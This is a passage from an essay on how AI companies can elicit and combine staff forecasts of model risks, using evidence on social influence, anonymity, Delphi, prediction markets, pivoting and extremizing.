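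*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) reports an experiment that found the same conflict between individual and group accuracy. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). In only one of the two conditions, participants could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer. Seeing the earlier choices made individuals more accurate on average but majorities less accurate.

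Frey and van de Rijt's appendix gives the number of correct majorities in each of the eight laboratory sessions for the 25 questions that most people answered correctly when alone.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices hidden | 24 | 24 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 21 | 179 |
| Earlier choices visible | 21 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 160 |

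Majorities were right in 90 percent of cases when people answered independently and in 80 percent when they could see earlier choices. Independent answers did better in seven of the eight sessions and equally well in the other.

Frey and van de Rijt then ran an online experiment that included groups of 100. Later participants eventually outvoted an early wrong majority on easy questions, but on hard questions an early wrong majority survived even after 100 people had answered. Their mathematical model explains the difference. With fairly strong influence, a question that 70 percent of people would answer correctly alone always ends with a large correct majority if enough people answer. A question that only 51 percent would answer correctly alone can settle with either 93 percent or 8 percent of people right, and the early votes can decide which.

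Seeing earlier choices sometimes helped groups on questions that most people would have gotten wrong alone. Online groups of 100 reached a correct majority on these questions 9 percent of the time when members answered independently, and still only 30 percent when they saw earlier choices. Groups of 15 did not benefit, and the researchers had not designed the experiments to study these questions. The result is still relevant to a staff who share a false belief, because a large independent vote would almost certainly confirm that belief.

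These findings fit with the gains in other experiments because participants saw each other's answers at different stages. In the 2017 study by Becker and colleagues, all participants first answered alone, so every group began with 40 separate opinions. When people instead answer one after another, most never record an independent opinion.

### How staff differ from the participants

Participants in these experiments mostly estimated facts that someone could look up or count. Forecasting the risks of an AI system differs in ways that could make influence more or less useful.

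Employees often have more information to exchange than the students in Zurich, who had little to teach each other about Swiss assault statistics. An employee may be the only one in the group who has read the results of a failed test. The gain from telling colleagues about it could be much larger than any gain in these experiments, provided that the employee describes the test and doesn't just state a number.

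However, the employees who hold firm may not be the accurate ones. With no past catastrophes to learn from, employees cannot know when to trust their own forecasts. An employee who refuses to change a forecast could be the best informed or the most committed to the product. Rank makes this problem worse. Lorenz and colleagues excluded persuasion and authority from their experiment, and Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát suspect that status and group norms have stronger effects in organizations than among the anonymous strangers they studied.

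The experiments therefore give some confidence that staff forecasts will move closer together once staff see each other's answers. Each company would have to check its own records to find out whether the forecasts also become more accurate.

### Sealed forecasts first, then one exchange

A company can keep most of the benefit of discussion and still know what its staff thought beforehand. The procedure has five steps:

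1. The organizer gives everyone the same question, evidence and deadline. Each person submits a forecast with a few sentences of reasons before any meeting on the subject, and nobody sees an answer until all are in.
2. The organizer stores these forecasts unchanged and summarizes them by a rule chosen in advance.
3. Everyone receives the full list of forecasts and reasons, in random order and without names. Small groups then discuss the parts of the question, with managers speaking last or not at all.
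4. Each person submits a second forecast, again without seeing the others' new answers.
5. The company reports both sets side by side and scores both if the question resolves.

The organizer should show forecasters the full list of answers rather than only the average, which seems to do more damage. In an experiment in Zurich, the truth moved further toward the edge of the range of students' estimates when they saw only the average than when they saw everyone's answers. A list also shows individual forecasts that an average would hide, such as one person's answer of 30 percent.

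Forecasters should make their first forecasts before seeing anyone else's, and those first forecasts should also stay private. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that the students' first answers seemed less varied on questions where others would later see their answers. They suggest that people may have felt uneasy about standing out and answered more conservatively. A company could reduce this pressure by telling staff beforehand that nobody will see their names next to their forecasts.

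No experiment described here shows that one round of exchange is better than two. In the 2017 study, more accurate people tended to revise less, and this tendency was stronger in the second revision than in the first. One round is a compromise that lets people learn what their colleagues know, takes little time, and leaves fewer chances for forecasts to converge without new information.

Suppose sixteen employees estimate the chance that outside testers will break a new safeguard within a month. Their sealed forecasts range from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 10. After they see each other's answers, their forecasts range from 4 to 10 percent, with a median of 6. A company that kept only the second set would report a near consensus. Readers need both sets to see that the employees disagreed widely beforehand.

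The written reasons help explain the shift. If someone pointed out that engineers had already fixed the weakness the testers would probably try, the lower figure may reflect that knowledge. If the reasons contain no new fact, the employees may have just moved toward the middle. Either way, the first set of forecasts better shows how much they disagreed. The company can decide which median to rely on once it has scored enough pairs of forecasts to see whether exchanges among its staff improve accuracy.

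Sealing the answers prevents influence only during the survey. Employees who have discussed the safeguard over lunch for months will already have influenced each other's first forecasts. An organizer can reduce this influence a little by asking early, for instance before a test report circulates or a senior colleague takes a public position.

### Markets with a visible price

An internal prediction market is nearly the opposite of a sealed survey, because traders can see the price from the start. Lorenz and colleagues compare the information they gave their students to a trader's knowledge of the last stock price. Traders also arrive one after another, as in a cascade.

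A market offers some protection that a show of hands lacks, because a trader can profit only by disagreeing with the price and being right. The further the price drifts from what people privately believe, the greater the reward for correcting it.

But this works only if traders trust their own evidence. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays one dollar if a safeguard fails, and an employee's own evidence suggests a 15 percent chance of failure. An employee who trusts that evidence would buy, expecting to gain 10 cents per contract. If the employee assumes that the other traders know better and settles on 6 percent, the expected gain is only 1 cent, and the employee may not bother to buy. The price then stays at 5 cents, and later traders may take its stability as further confirmation that 5 percent is about right. *The effect of macroscopic herd inputs on individual investment behaviour*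 reports experimental evidence that the strength and persistence of a herd both affect how much people use others' actions to change their own.

A large trader can also move the price, much as a central person can sway a group. That helps when the trader is well informed, but nobody can tell from the price alone whether one person or fifty moved it.

A company can combine a market with sealed forecasts. Before trading opens, it can ask every participant for a private probability and use the answers to set the opening price, so that the first few traders do not determine it. It can also ask anyone who joins later for a private probability before showing them the price. These later answers can reveal disagreement that the price does not show, for example if late joiners keep answering 15 percent while the price stays at 5.

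## Deciding what anonymity can correct

Staff of an AI company may all report a low risk because they believe the risk is low, or because they think reporting a higher one would be unwise. Anonymity directly helps only with the second problem.

### Concealment and sincere error

Two equations separate these problems:

reported forecast = private belief + concealment

private belief = truth + shared error + individual error

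Concealment is what people report minus what they believe, so it is negative when they understate a risk. For a one-time event, "truth" here means the probability someone would give if they weighed all the available evidence correctly.

In an invented example, outsiders put the chance of a serious accident with a company's model at 20 percent. The company's staff privately believe it is 8 percent, on average, but report 3 percent when they sign their forecasts. If the company makes the survey anonymous and the staff trust that it is, their average forecast rises to 8 percent. This closes 5 of the 17 percentage points between the signed forecasts and the outsiders' forecast. The other 12 points remain because they reflect what the staff believe.

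Those 12 points could be an error by the staff or by the outsiders. If the outsiders' 20 percent is correct, the staff share an error of −12 points. If unpublished test results justify the staff's 8 percent, the outsiders are 12 points too high.

Averaging doesn't remove concealment when colleagues all shade their answers in the same direction. A company that estimates a constant bias from old signed forecasts therefore measures concealment and sincere error together. Suppose the correct forecast is 20 percent, and staff average 3 percent when they sign their forecasts and 8 percent when they are anonymous. If the company has learned to add 17 points to signed forecasts and still adds 17 after switching to an anonymous survey, it will get 25 percent.

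Employees can also conceal low estimates of risk. In a company where most people talk about catastrophe, an employee who thinks the danger is tiny may report a higher figure to avoid seeming careless. Anonymity would then lower the average forecast.

### Going along in public and in private

This split matches the distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955 between normative influence, which leads people to conform because others expect them to, and informational influence, which leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from a psychology textbook, explains that informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. Anonymity should therefore weaken normative influence but leave informational influence largely intact.

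Deutsch and Gerard tested this in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, using a task that Solomon Asch had made famous. A participant says which of three lines is as long as a fourth, after other people have confidently given a wrong answer. In one version, the participant sat with the others and answered aloud. In another, participants sat in separate cubicles, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed what the others had chosen.

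In 24 trials where the majority was wrong, people who answered face to face went along with it about 7.1 times on average. People who answered anonymously did so about 5.9 times, so anonymity prevented only about one in six of these errors. In another version, the answers were still anonymous, but the experimenters promised theater tickets to the groups that made the fewest mistakes. People then went along with the wrong majority about 12.5 times, so giving strangers a common goal roughly doubled their conformity.

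Students who wrote down their own answer before seeing other people's answers conformed much less, even when they expected to throw the paper away. This is another reason to seal the first forecasts.

The one-in-six figure is weak evidence of how much an AI company's staff conceal. The students risked brief embarrassment, while an employee may fear losing a promotion, so concealment could account for a larger share of the error at a company. But colleagues have also had years to persuade each other, which would increase the error from sincere beliefs too.

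### Doubts that everyone hides

Staff who conceal their views can mislead each other as well as the organizer. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group privately doubt something while each believes that the others accept it. Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, found that Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. They can't have been right on average, because the average student's comfort is the average of their own ratings. They had seen how other students behaved at parties but did not know what those students thought.

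Engineers at an AI company could make the same mistake about a safeguard. If seven out of ten doubt it but only the other three speak up in meetings, each doubter may conclude that they have missed something.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied why people keep such doubts to themselves. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. One of his main examples is the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. The regimes had looked stable partly because their opponents hid their views, and each protest showed other opponents that they were less alone than they had thought. Kuran also described people misrepresenting what they know or believe, which is closer to what happens in a staff forecast. He argued that this impoverishes public discussion and, in time, changes what people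 privately believe.

Suppose employees' private estimates of the risk average 8 percent, but they see only each other's signed forecasts, which average 3 percent. Each employee then updates their estimate, giving a weight of 0.6 to their own belief and 0.4 to the average of their colleagues' forecasts. The average private estimate falls to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 percent. An anonymous survey would now bring the staff's answer up to 6 percent, not 8, because the concealment in the signed forecasts has led employees to sincerely share a 2-point error.

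If the company had shown employees their colleagues' anonymous forecasts instead, the average belief would have stayed at 8 percent. Anonymity therefore helps more when a company introduces it before people have spent years adjusting to each other's guarded answers.

### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure built on anonymity is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organizer summarizes the answers without names and sends the summary back, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In an early application, the organizers asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and moved much closer together over the following rounds. Nobody knew the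 correct number, so the organizers could not tell from the convergence whether the experts had become more accurate.

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from the later evidence. Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and attributed the consensus it produces to pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, were more favorable. In their count, Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

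That is a reasonable case for Delphi over an open meeting. But many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, and a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvement was. It also can't separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of several rounds of feedback, because Delphi always combines the two.

### When anonymous people share a wrong answer

Girard, Pavlova and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, tested a stripped-down form of Delphi. They gave 52 university students five questions and ten chances to answer each one. After every round, students saw how many of the people connected to them had chosen each answer, but not who. They could not talk. (The students in the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues were anonymous to each other too.)

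The students chose between a right answer, a wrong answer and "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one earned none, and "I am not sure" earned 6, so students could expect to earn more from a definite answer only if they were more than 60 percent confident in it. This let the researchers distinguish students who knew that they didn't know the answer from students who were confidently wrong.

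| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets | 41% | 35% | 24% | 60% |
| Which cards to turn over to test a rule | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |
| Name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 55% | 78% |
| Whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 41% | 27% | 32% | 59% |
| Whether a picture has more white or black dots | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |

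The card and dot questions make the most useful comparison. Only a quarter of the students answered each question correctly at first. On the dot question, most of the others said they were unsure, and the researchers had announced that somebody in the group knew the answer. By the tenth round, 82 percent had it right. On the card question, a logic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, almost half of the students were confident in a wrong answer at first, and ten rounds of anonymous feedback raised the share of right answers by 2 percentage points.

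Across all the questions, about 90 percent of the students who began with the right answer kept it in later rounds. About half of those who began unsure ended up right, compared with about a quarter of those who began wrong. Anonymous feedback mostly helped students who already knew they were unsure. A staff that confidently shares a false belief about its safeguards is like the students with the card puzzle.

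Girard and colleagues also found that students' answers followed those of the people connected to them, even on logic questions that each could have solved alone. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the change came from influence. In an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, most groups converged on the right answer to the widget question although a wrong answer was much more common at first, so influence doesn't always spread a common mistake. Those participants typed a number, whereas the students in the 2016 experiment chose between two ranges. Girard and colleagues suggest that people can check an exact number more easily.

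An anonymous minority may be able to correct a shared mistake when colleagues can verify what it says. If an employee reports that a particular prompt defeats a safeguard, colleagues can try the prompt, but they have nothing to test if the employee only reports a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Economists who forecast without names

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, offers a much longer record. The bank never publishes names with forecasts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It gives each economist a confidential identification number and thanks recent contributors in a separate list. The economists also answer without knowing each other's predictions, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* points out. The survey thus removes much of the public pressure on them and keeps them from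 influencing each other while it is under way.

Large shared errors remain. Reia and Fontanari examined 8,650 of the survey's average forecasts and calculated how far each should have missed if the economists had been unbiased and independent. For example, if 36 economists' forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of their average is 0.2 points, so the average should miss by more than about 0.4 points only 5 percent of the time. The actual averages missed by more than their equivalent margins in 85 percent of cases.

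The economists could not have avoided some of this bias. A pandemic or a financial crisis makes everyone miss in the same direction, and the test counts that as bias too. Leaving names off forecasts cannot remove errors caused by a shared surprise or a shared belief.

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* covers 15,455 sets of forecasts from the same survey. A randomly chosen economist missed by 22 percent on average, and the average of the group's forecasts missed by 20 percent. Averaging dozens of anonymous, separately prepared forecasts therefore reduced the average error by only about a tenth. A few very large misses raise both figures, since the group's average came within 5 percent of the outcome in more than half the cases.

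The study also rejects the popular explanation that errors scatter evenly around the truth and cancel out, on the grounds that lopsided sets of forecasts were hardly less accurate than symmetrical ones. That argument is weaker, because forecasts can be symmetrical around a wrong number.

### Named and anonymous forecasts compared

The survey has no comparable group of economists who sign their forecasts, so it cannot show what anonymity achieved. A change at the data company Thomson Reuters comes closer to an experiment. Some analysts who forecast companies' earnings became anonymous on its service, while others remained identified. *Anonymous Forecasts*, a working paper by Lin and three coauthors, compared the two groups before and after the switch. The analysts who became anonymous issued less optimistic and more accurate forecasts than the others.

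The improvement was larger among analysts whom readers could not easily identify in other ways, as one would expect if anonymity caused it. It was also larger at brokerages that had no existing investment banking business with the company being analyzed. Lin concludes that anonymous analysts face less pressure from their employers to please clients, which could include prospective ones. This is the best evidence here that anonymity can remove a bias, and the bias came from people with a financial reason to sound positive.

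Economists who sign their forecasts have a different incentive, because they may want to be noticed. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied a *Business Week* survey that named the forecasters. He found that as economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate, which he attributes to concern for reputation.

Stark (1997) repeated the test on the Philadelphia survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark attributed the conflict to a difference in method between the two surveys. Anonymity is one obvious difference, and *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* notes that one might expect it to weaken strategic forecasting. But the surveys may differ in many other ways, so the contrast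 is only suggestive.

Signing their forecasts can also make forecasters more cautious. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, studied 226,851 signed growth forecasts from 45 countries. Suppose the last published average forecast was 2 percent growth and an economist privately expects 3 percent. If she reports 2.5 percent to stay near the others, growth will be above her forecast more than half the time. If she reports 4 percent to stand out, growth will usually be below her forecast.

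Using this test, Rülke and colleagues found exaggeration in most industrial economies and herding in emerging ones. Forecasters tended to herd when uncertainty was high. However, *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) reports that different tests give conflicting results on the same kind of data, and that some can indicate imitation where there is none.

Employees who forecast the risks of their own company's models probably resemble the analysts more than the economists, since their income depends on that company. A well-known researcher with a public reputation for foresight might resemble the economists. An organizer who makes staff forecasts anonymous should therefore not assume that the risk estimates will rise.

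### What revealed dissent can do

Anonymity can recover the percentage points that employees conceal, and it can also show colleagues that they agree less than they thought. Suppose the staff's average private belief of 8 percent comes from five employees who believe 2, 4, 7, 10 and 17 percent, but who report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent under their names. Colleagues who see only the signed forecasts could conclude that everybody agrees the risk is small. With anonymous forecasts, they would learn that two of the five put it at 10 percent or more.

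Now suppose the employee who believes the figure is 17 percent explains anonymously that a safeguard failed in a test few people heard about. If the others find this convincing, the average might rise to 12 percent in the next round. The company would then have recovered 9 of the 17 points. Anonymity by itself could recover only 5 of those, and the other 4 would come from evidence the employee had been afraid to mention.

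Seeing someone else dissent can also embolden people who have no new evidence. In the experiments Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), participants who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer on about 37 percent of trials. When one other person answered correctly, participants gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often. That person was in the room with them, and an unsigned forecast on a list may be less encouraging.

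Anonymity does not help if nobody holds a dissenting view. If the five employees privately estimate 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 percent because they all relied on the same flawed test, their anonymous forecasts will show a real consensus, and the next round will start from the same mistake.

### What anonymity costs

People may take less care over a forecast that nobody can hold them to. Girard and colleagues mention criticism that anonymity and repeated rounds lead Delphi participants to lose interest and give poor answers. But accountability to a manager does not always help. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments and concluded that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must justify a judgment to someone whose views they don't know. When they do know the person's views, they tend to conform to them. Staff usually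 know what their managers hope to hear, so it makes sense for staff to explain their reasoning to an outside scorer instead.

Complete anonymity also prevents anyone from building a track record. The company can score the group's average, but it can't learn which employees forecast well or how strongly their errors correlate. Lasting pseudonyms solve this problem by having each employee use the same code in every survey, while an outside organization keeps the list that links codes to names.

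Pseudonyms need a rule for job changes. When an economist in the Philadelphia survey moves to another firm, the Philadelphia Fed tries to judge whether the forecasts belong to the economist or the firm, and assigns the identification number accordingly. A company that wants to score individual judgment should let people keep their pseudonyms when they change teams. But the longer someone uses a pseudonym, the easier it becomes to work out who they are. A pseudonym that first appears in March and is always used to comment on biological weapons may point to one recent hire.

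In a small team, colleagues can often guess who said what, even when answers carry no identifying code. If a manager sees that a team of four gave an average forecast of 8 percent, and three members mention that they each answered 2 percent, the manager can work out that the fourth answered 26 percent. Background questions can also identify people. If a survey of 200 employees asks for one of eight teams, four levels of seniority and five lengths of service, there are 160 possible combinations, an average of 1.25 employees for each. The organizer can avoid much of this by asking for few personal details and reporting no results for small groups. Written reasons are harder to protect, because the most valuable one may describe something only one person saw.

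Randomized response, a technique the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, can protect people's privacy even from the organizer. In one version, each employee secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put the risk above 10 percent. If 48 of 80 employees answer "yes", about 40 did so because of the coin. That leaves about 8 of the 40 or so who got tails, or 20 percent, who think the risk is that high, and nobody can tell who they are. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everybody answered honestly, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points instead of 4 or 5.

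### Splitting the staff at random

A company can estimate how much its staff conceal by randomly assigning half of them to answer under their names and the other half to answer anonymously, with the same questions, evidence and deadline. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in what they know and believe, so a difference between their answers should come from whether they gave their names. Randomizing within each team makes the comparison more precise. Employees should not discuss the questions until everyone has answered.

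In the running example, the staff who sign their forecasts would average about 3 percent and the anonymous half about 8 percent. The gap of 5 percentage points estimates how much staff conceal when they sign. Both halves share the same errors, so these cancel in the comparison. Asking more staff therefore keeps improving the estimate of concealment, although it soon stops improving the forecast itself.

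A very small staff still makes it hard to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 4 points in the signed half and 10 in the anonymous half. With 40 employees, the gap between the two halves' averages has a standard error of √(16/20 + 100/20), or 2.4 points, so a 5-point gap is just over two standard errors from zero. With 16 employees, the standard error is 3.8 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap. The company would need about 73 employees to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point gap.

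The table shows how an organizer might read several possible results when outsiders answer 20 percent.

| Signed half | Anonymous half | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | Some concealment, but most of the gap to outsiders is sincere |
| 3% | 18% | Mostly concealment |
| 3% | 3% | Little concealment, or employees do not trust the anonymity |
| 12% | 8% | Employees overstate their worry under their names |

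The third row is the hardest to interpret. Employees who suspect that managers can trace their answers will adjust them in both halves, so the gap will understate how much they conceal. The company can test for this by having an outside organization collect the answers on that organization's system and checking whether the anonymous average changes. It can also ask everyone to guess the average of their colleagues' anonymous answers. If the real average is 8 percent and the typical guess is 3 percent, the staff are misjudging what their colleagues believe, which is called pluralistic ignorance, and showing them the result may change later discussions.

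The gap can also overstate concealment, because anonymous employees may answer carelessly or inflate a figure to push the company toward caution. Scores on resolved questions help distinguish these explanations. The anonymous half should be more accurate, as Lin's analysts were, if anonymity mainly removes concealment, and less accurate if it mainly invites carelessness or protest.

After the split, the anonymous staff and the outsiders still differ by 12 points, and promising staff more secrecy will not explain that gap. Outcomes can show which group was closer. If about 8 of 100 comparable events happen, the staff probably had inside knowledge. If about 20 happen, the staff shared an error they sincerely believed.

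## Combining staff forecasts and adding outsiders

A company whose staff sincerely share an error can respond by combining their forecasts with a better rule than the plain average, or by bringing in forecasters who do not share the error. Changing the rule costs less, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Subtracting a known lean

If a company knew its staff's constant bias exactly, it could remove it completely by subtracting it from their forecasts. In practice the company has only an estimate, so subtracting it introduces the estimate's error.

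The sixteen employees' average forecast of a dangerous-skills score has a variance of 137.5 and leans 10 points too low. If the company has scored them on five earlier questions, it can estimate the lean with a variance of 137.5/5, or 27.5. Subtracting the estimate removes 100 from the expected squared error and adds 27.5, so the typical miss falls from 15.4 points to 12.8. It would fall to 11.7 if the company knew the lean exactly. If the true lean were only 3 points, the subtraction would remove 9 and add 27.5, making the forecast worse. The correction helps on average only when the lean is larger than the standard error of its estimate, here 5.2 points.

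It also doesn't correct shared errors that vary from question to question. Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated their language models with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. This removed the models' overall bias, but the errors that copies of a model shared on particular questions stayed as large as before.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that needs no past forecasts. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and also predicts how many of the others will say yes. The organizer then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

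One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, probably because they knew only that it is a large, historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg and could see why others would get it wrong, so they expected to be in the minority. As a result, people predicted more "yes" votes than there were, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

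In an invented example, forty employees of a company say whether a safeguard will survive a month of outside testing. Twenty-eight say yes, and on average they predict that 90 percent of the staff will agree. The other twelve, who have seen an early test go badly, say no but predict that 75 percent will say yes. The average prediction is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75, or 85.5 percent. Only 70 percent say yes, so the rule chooses "no".

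Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly and the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

The art prices are the closest parallel to forecasting a rare danger. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when a work is unfamiliar. This is sensible for each of them, but a vote counts the same shared knowledge once per person. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about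 a quarter. Employees who know that most product launches go well could similarly outvote colleagues who correctly warn of a danger.

Unlike a prediction market, the rule works on questions whose answers nobody can ever check. It is easier to manipulate, though, because an employee who wants a certain answer to win can deliberately predict few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers. A company would also struggle to confirm that the rule helps its own staff. In simulations with 30 people and 50 questions, the rule had a statistically significant advantage over a majority vote in only 40 percent of runs.

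### Pivoting away from what everyone knows

For numerical forecasts, Palley and Soll proposed a related method, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each employee gives a forecast and guesses the average of everyone else's. If the average forecast is higher than the average guess, the staff's private evidence probably supports a higher number than their shared evidence does, so the organizer raises the combined forecast.

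Suppose all sixteen employees have read a report that suggests the model will score 40. Eight have also run their own tests. Their results differ but average 72, which will be the model's actual score. Each tester gives the report and their own result equal weight, so the testers' forecasts average 56. The other eight forecast 40, so the average of all sixteen forecasts is 48.

The eight who have only the report expect everyone to say 40. A typical tester believes the score will be about 56, and so expects the other testers' results to average 56 and their forecasts to average 48, halfway between those results and the report. About half the staff have no results of their own, so the tester guesses an overall average of about 44. The average of all sixteen guesses is then 42, which is 6 points below the average forecast. There are two standard corrections:

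minimal pivot = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess) = 48 + 6 = 54

neutral pivot = average forecast + 2 × (average forecast − average guess) = 48 + 12 = 60

Both are closer to 72 than the plain average is. To reach 72, the organizer would have to add four times the gap, and choosing that multiple requires knowing how many employees have private evidence and how heavily they weight it.

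Rilling introduced the larger correction in *Neutral Pivoting* (2024). He proved that in a large crowd that fits this model, doubling the gap is the largest correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average. He also compared the methods on twelve existing datasets, some from Palley and Soll's experiments. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for six of the datasets, each in its own units.

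| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone has seen different extra flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Biased coins, some have seen different extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Biased coins, some have seen the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Basketball tournament, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

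The neutral pivot beat the plain average on all twelve datasets, though sometimes by very little. The coin experiments are the most useful for a company. When some people had each seen different extra flips, the minimal pivot reduced the error by 16 percent. When they had all seen the same extra flips, it reduced the error by 8 percent, which could have been chance. Employees who all learned of a problem from the same confidential memo are like the people who saw the same flips.

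Pivoting also helps less when probabilities are near zero, where forecasts of catastrophe usually lie. The online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* shows that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50 percent and less when it was near 0 or 100. Near zero, the correction can even produce a negative probability. If staff forecast 3 percent on average and guess that their colleagues will say 7, the minimal pivot is −1 percent. Rilling replaced such values with 0, but that 0 does not show that a danger cannot happen.

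An organizer who asks for both numbers must keep them separate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) accuses the institute of confusing them. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute presented the results as probabilities, such as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. A panelist who is certain that progress will be rapid may still expect a third of the panel to call it moderate.

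### Pushing an average toward 0 or 1

Another common adjustment, extremizing, makes an average probability more extreme. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used this formula, where p is the average forecast:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

When the constant a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. A larger a moves it away from 50 percent.

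The main reason to extremize the average forecast is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is more cautious as a result. Suppose an event starts with a 50 percent chance, and five employees each have a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Someone who knew all five pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, reaching 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent, but the average of the five forecasts is still 60 percent. If all five employees had instead read the same report, 60 percent would be correct, and extremizing would count the same evidence five times.

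*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. The most likely amount of extremizing needed rises with the diversity of the forecasters' information and with the total amount they hold. Baron and colleagues found a similar pattern in a forecasting tournament on international events. The best extremizing constant for the average forecast was 3.08 among people who rated themselves less expert on a question and 2.43 among those who rated themselves more expert, presumably because the experts felt they were missing less information. These forecasters were not recruited from a single organization. For colleagues who read the same reports, the best constant is probably much closer to 1.

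Using the wrong constant can be dangerous when the forecast is low. If staff put a risk at 5 percent, a constant of 2.5 reduces it to 0.06 percent. Extremizing from 50 percent can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) instead defines extremizing as moving away from the probability that people would have given before seeing their evidence. Suppose that probability was 1 percent, and two employees have separate evidence, each enough on its own to raise it to 5 percent. Together, their evidence justifies a forecast of about 22 percent. The formula above, with a constant of 2, gives 0.3 percent.

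The organizer should also choose the constant before seeing any forecasts. As *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out, extremizing gives whoever combines the forecasts an extra number to choose, and a company could pick one that makes its risk look small.

### When nobody holds the missing evidence

Surprisingly popular voting and pivoting both use the difference between what people believe and what they think others believe. This difference is useful only if some employees have the missing evidence and know that most of their colleagues don't. If all forty employees think the safeguard will hold and expect everyone to agree, their votes match their predictions and neither method changes the forecast.

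When employees don't realize how widely a belief is shared, the surprisingly popular rule and the minimal pivot can treat it as private evidence and give it more weight. Employees may think, for example, that they reached their confidence in the company on their own, by watching its work. Suppose 95 percent of them say that the safeguard will hold, but they predict on average that only 80 percent will say so. "It will hold" is then the surprisingly popular answer. Similarly, if they put the chance of failure at 5 percent and guess that their colleagues will say 8 percent, the minimal pivot lowers the forecast to 2 percent. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because his model assumes that people can tell which of their information is shared.

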